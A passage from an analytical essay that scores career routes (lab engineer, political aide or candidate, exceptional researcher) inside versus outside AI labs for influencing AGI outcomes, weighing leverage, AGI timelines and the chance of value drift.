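| End of 2046 | When AGI arrives | 0.19 / 0.76 | 86 / 68 | 14 / 11 |

The engineer does better outside in every case. Even if lab staff keep their leverage until AGI, the engineer's weight inside the lab would have to be four times higher than assumed for the lab to be the better choice. Someone who joins a very small team or organises a large group of colleagues could have that much weight, but most people can't count on doing either.

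The politically skilled person should always choose politics over a lab. Even if their chance of becoming an aide were 1% instead of 20%, that route would still be slightly better than the best lab position in the main calculation. Running for office is useless if AGI comes by 2029, because the law would come too late. If AGI takes 20 years, running for office is nearly as good as being an aide, and someone would have time to start as an aide and run later.

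The ranking of the routes changes only for the exceptional researcher. The lab is better if researchers keep their leverage until AGI, and outside work is better in each case where they lose it sooner. The date of AGI matters much less than how long before it researchers lose their leverage. The comparison therefore favours the lab for exceptional researchers who think AI will need expert human direction until AGI, and outside work for those who expect the labs to automate research well before then.

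The researcher's choice also depends on whether Elmore is right. In the main calculation, a lab job would tie with outside work at 62 points if the chance of keeping to the original aim were 80% in both. If only one person in ten kept to their aim in a lab, outside work would score higher in every row of the table. If researchers keep their leverage until AGI, the lab is the better choice as long as their chance of keeping to their aim there is above 40%, whatever the date of AGI. Someone who takes Carlsmith's precautions might reasonably hope for a chance higher than 40%.

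Someone who wants power for its own sake can set *d* to 100% everywhere, since they will probably keep pursuing their own interests. The engineer and the politically skilled person would still do better outside the labs if they want to change decisions. The exceptional researcher's two options tie in the main calculation, so the researcher might choose the lab for its higher pay.

The formula leaves out harm. Someone who changes their mind scores zero, even if they then work hard for the other side, and a job that speeds up AGI loses no points. For people worried about safety, both omissions make working at a lab look better than it is, especially in jobs that make models more powerful.

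It also treats each position separately, although a lab job can help someone get the next one. Suppose an engineer already has an offer from a lab, and two years there would double their chance of later joining an outside evaluator, from 20% to 40%. They would start having an effect outside after three years instead of one. The outside job would then be worth 0.91 points if their chance of keeping to their aim stayed at 80%, or 0.57 if the lab reduced that chance to 50%, compared with 0.69 for applying outside now.
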